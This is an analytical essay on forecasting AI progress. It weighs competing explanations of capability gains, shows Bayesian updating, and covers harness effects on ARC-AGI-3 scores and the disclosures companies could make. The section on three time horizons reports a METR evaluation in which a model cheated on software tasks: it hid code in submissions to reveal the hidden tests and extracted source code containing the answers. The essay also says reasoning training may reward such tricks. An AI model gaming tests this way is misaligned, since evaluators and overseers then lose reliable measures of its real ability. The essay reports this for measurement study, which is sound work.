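If the reasoning-training view is right, developers will keep finding more problems to train on and better methods. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute will improve models about as much as the last one, even if the base model stays the same.

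On the longer-thinking view, most of the gains since o1 come from spending more on each answer, and these gains will fade as the cost of AI work approaches the cost of human work.

On the feedback view, AI does a growing share of AI research, so progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of chips and staff grows no faster than before.

The longer-thinking view is the hardest to combine with the others. If most gains come from longer answers and will soon run out, reasoning training can't keep producing improvements at the same rate, and automated researchers will stop improving just when the feedback view requires them to get better. The longer-thinking view also conflicts with the pretraining view about the years since 2024, although pretraining could again determine the rate of progress once longer thinking gets too expensive.

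The pretraining and reasoning-training views are easier to reconcile, because a better base model makes reasoning training more productive. They disagree mainly about how much progress happens between pretraining runs. The feedback view is about who finds the improvements, so it is compatible with both, except for a strict version of the pretraining view in which new methods work only in ever larger runs. Those runs need more chips, which automated researchers can't supply.

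### What each view predicts

| Observation | Pretraining | Reasoning training | Longer thinking | Feedback | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at a fixed token budget | Rise with each new base model | Rise steadily | Hardly rise | Rise ever faster | Partly observed: o3 and GPT-5 each needed about a third as many tokens as the model before |
| Cost relative to a human | Steady | Steady or falling | Rises towards 100% | Falls | Observed on one benchmark: steady at about 3% |
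| Gains between pretraining runs | Small | Large | Large only with longer answers | Large and growing | Partly observed: o3 beat o1, reportedly on the same base model |
| Slope of reasoning training | Steeper only with a better base model | Holds or steepens | Shallow at equal answer length | Steepens as AI finds better methods | Observed up to o3, but not since |
| Gap between tidy and messy work | Narrows as base models improve | Narrows where companies train for messy work | Remains where more thinking doesn't help | Narrows first in AI research | Gap observed, trend unclear |
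| Progress when compute growth slows | Slows too | Slows, but less if methods improve | Slows, because long answers need chips | Continues or speeds up | Not observed |

The cost results are the clearest evidence against the longer-thinking view. In Woodruff's analysis, AI's cost stayed at around 3% of the human cost as tasks got longer. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes a sharper test that compares an old and a new model at several budgets, each set as a share of the human cost. If the new model completes longer tasks than the old one even at 3% of the human cost, that counts against the longer-thinking view, while an improvement that appears only at 50% supports it.

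There is also new evidence on messy work from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they updated METR's time-horizon chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result matters for the feedback view because designing good tests is part of AI research. But every model failed that task, as every model failed Hong's test at Epoch AI, so neither result can show whether models are getting closer to success.

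Naam estimates that agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's choice to time people who are new to the work could explain up to a factor of ten of this gap. If it explains the full factor of ten, the remaining factor of three or four would equal seven to eight months of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. The benchmark estimates are also uncertain because they rely on a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon, so an index score that is five points too high would double the estimated horizon.

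### How far one result moves a forecast

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a forecaster gives the longer-thinking view and the reasoning-training view a 50% chance each. She thinks the chance of TAI by some chosen year is 15% if the longer-thinking view is right and 45% if the reasoning-training view is. Her combined forecast is

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%.

She then learns that a new model has made a large gain at a fixed token budget, and she considers this three times as likely on the reasoning-training view. The odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, so she now gives that view 75%, and her forecast becomes

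0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 45% = 37.5%.

That is only 7.5 points higher, even though few results in this field are three times as likely on one view as on another. Even proof of the reasoning-training view would raise her forecast only to 45%, the probability she gives TAI by that year if the view is right. Her remaining uncertainty is about things this test doesn't measure, such as how capable AI must be to transform the economy.

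A second result of the same strength would raise her forecast to 42%, and a third to about 44%, if each were independent of the others. But such results are seldom independent. If a new model gets a higher index score and also has a longer time horizon, the two results are largely the same evidence.

An unreliable test moves the forecast even less. Suppose a working test would produce this result 60% of the time if the reasoning-training view is right and 20% of the time if the longer-thinking view is right. But the test has an even chance of being faulty, and a faulty test produces the result 40% of the time under either view. The overall chances are 50% and 30%, so the result is only about 1.7 times as likely under the reasoning-training view. Her forecast rises to 33.75%, half as far as before.

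How much her date moves depends on how quickly her probability of TAI rises each year. If it rises by five points a year around the chosen year, a 7.5-point change moves her date by 18 months, and a 3.75-point change moves it by nine months.

METR's study of Anthropic found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, and people changed their views to different degrees in response. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. In his view, the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute holds research back, though the shortage could still slow research later. He adds that the faster progress must have some cause, so anyone who doubts that AI did the extra work should conclude that research effort brings more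 progress than they had thought.

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had expected something like this. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone with that expectation should change their views much more in response to the same finding.

### Three horizons for one model

The way evaluators score a model's attempts can change its time horizon more than a year of progress does. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

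| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over 18 months of progress.

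None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon this long.

METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use that conclusion as evidence that the trend continued.

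More reasoning training might make cheating worse, because it also rewards tricks that get past the check. The longer-horizon models that forecasters most want to measure may therefore be the ones that cheat most. METR also notes that how much models cheat depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so different instructions could change the measured horizon.

### Two scores on the same games

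GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table gives the score and the cost of the whole run at four of the model's six reasoning settings.

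| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The measured benefit of longer thinking depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there can hardly go any higher. In both harnesses, the run with maximum effort also cost the least, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

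OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. It also reports that the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again before every move.

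Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a difference between the harnesses look like progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, much of the launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement. Other tests don't show an improvement this large. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra's index score is 166 and Sol's is 162. That four-point difference equals between three and four months of progress at the recent rate.

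Which harness to use depends on the forecast. Predictions of what customers can do with AI should use the score from the best available system. To measure a trend, forecasters need the same harness throughout, even if it makes every model look worse than it is in practice. Neither score is good evidence about messy work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges.

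### Hidden and mixed causes

To calculate how much performance improves as compute for reasoning training grows, a forecaster needs to know at least how much more compute a company used for one model than for another. Without that figure, which is missing for GPT-5, a smaller improvement could mean either that returns have fallen or that the company used less compute for training.

Giving an outside evaluator access to secret data doesn't fully solve this. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remain quite unsure how to interpret it. Publishing everything would let others check METR's reasoning but might not end the disagreement.

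If a base model learns from the written reasoning of earlier models, comparing it with its reasoning version can also favour the pretraining view even when most of the improvement came from reasoning training. Suppose a base model scores 40% on a test and reasoning training raises it to 60%. The company adds the model's best reasoning to the data for its next base model, which scores 52% before reasoning training and 66% after. Pretraining seems to have added 12 points, and the gain from reasoning training seems to have fallen from 20 points to 14. But if the new base model would have scored only 43% without the borrowed reasoning, nine of the 12 points came from the earlier reasoning training. These numbers are invented, but DeepSeek did train V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1.

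Companies also tend to change several things at once, such as the base model and the harness. Each company releases only a handful of major models a year, which is too few to separate the effects of those changes statistically.

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration is an example. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that continued after METR's study came out, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

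If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, both companies' scores should now continue along straight lines. On the feedback view, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper and OpenAI's should bend upwards a second time. One difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have waited months before training such models on a large scale, which outsiders can't check.

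Another reading combines the pretraining and feedback views. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. The jump could come from pretraining and the steeper slope from feedback. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models share a pretrained base with public ones. Each differs from its public counterpart by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If they do share a base, these small differences would fit the pretraining view, but versions made close together would differ little on any view.

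Differences in spending are a further complication. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, Anthropic's horizon should double about 26% more often than OpenAI's for this reason alone. This comparison is rough because the spending includes chips that serve customers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI.

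### Disclosures and experiments that would help most

Companies could make several of these tests possible without publishing their methods. With each release, a company could state whether the base model is new, whether its training data included text from reasoning models, and how much compute each training stage used relative to the previous model. These ratios would be enough to calculate the slope of reasoning training, even if the amounts stayed secret. The company could also report scores at three or four fixed token budgets, with the cost and harness for each. ARC Prize has decided to report both harnesses from now on.

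Data on real work would help measure the gap between performance on tidy and messy tasks. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths, and Naam wants Anthropic and others to do the same. The data would be more useful if companies also gave each new model the same sample of old tasks, since success rates could understate improvement if newer models are assigned harder work.

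Anthropic doesn't want to help its competitors, but in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its progress. Sarma and colleagues expect competition and fear of regulation to make companies reluctant to share such measurements on their own. They suggest that companies agree on standard measures, possibly with a government's help.

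Experiments could separate the effects of a better base model from those of more reasoning training, which disclosures can't do. A company could train two versions each of an old and a new base model, one with a little reasoning training and one with a lot, then test all four with the same harness and token budget. Suppose the old model scores 40% with a little reasoning training and 50% with a lot, while the new one scores 52% and 70%. The new base model alone adds 12 points and the extra reasoning training alone adds 10, but together they add 30, so 8 points come from the combination. If the company also trained a copy of the new base model without any text from reasoning models, it could measure how much of the 12 points came from earlier reasoning training.

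Outside tests must be replaced regularly because leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing the best models within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. They recommend evaluators who are independent of AI companies and keep some of their questions secret. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. If two people each complete 50 month-long tasks, their 16,700 hours of work cost about $2 million at $120 an hour. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

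The feedback view needs a test inside an AI company. METR struggled to find programmers willing to work without AI, but a company could avoid this problem by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one. If the newer model speeds up research, teams using it should find more improvements with the same number of chips. The company could also hold a few teams' compute fixed for six months while giving them every new model. If their rate of discovery kept rising, forecasters would have evidence before 2030 that a general slowdown in chip growth is less likely to stop progress.
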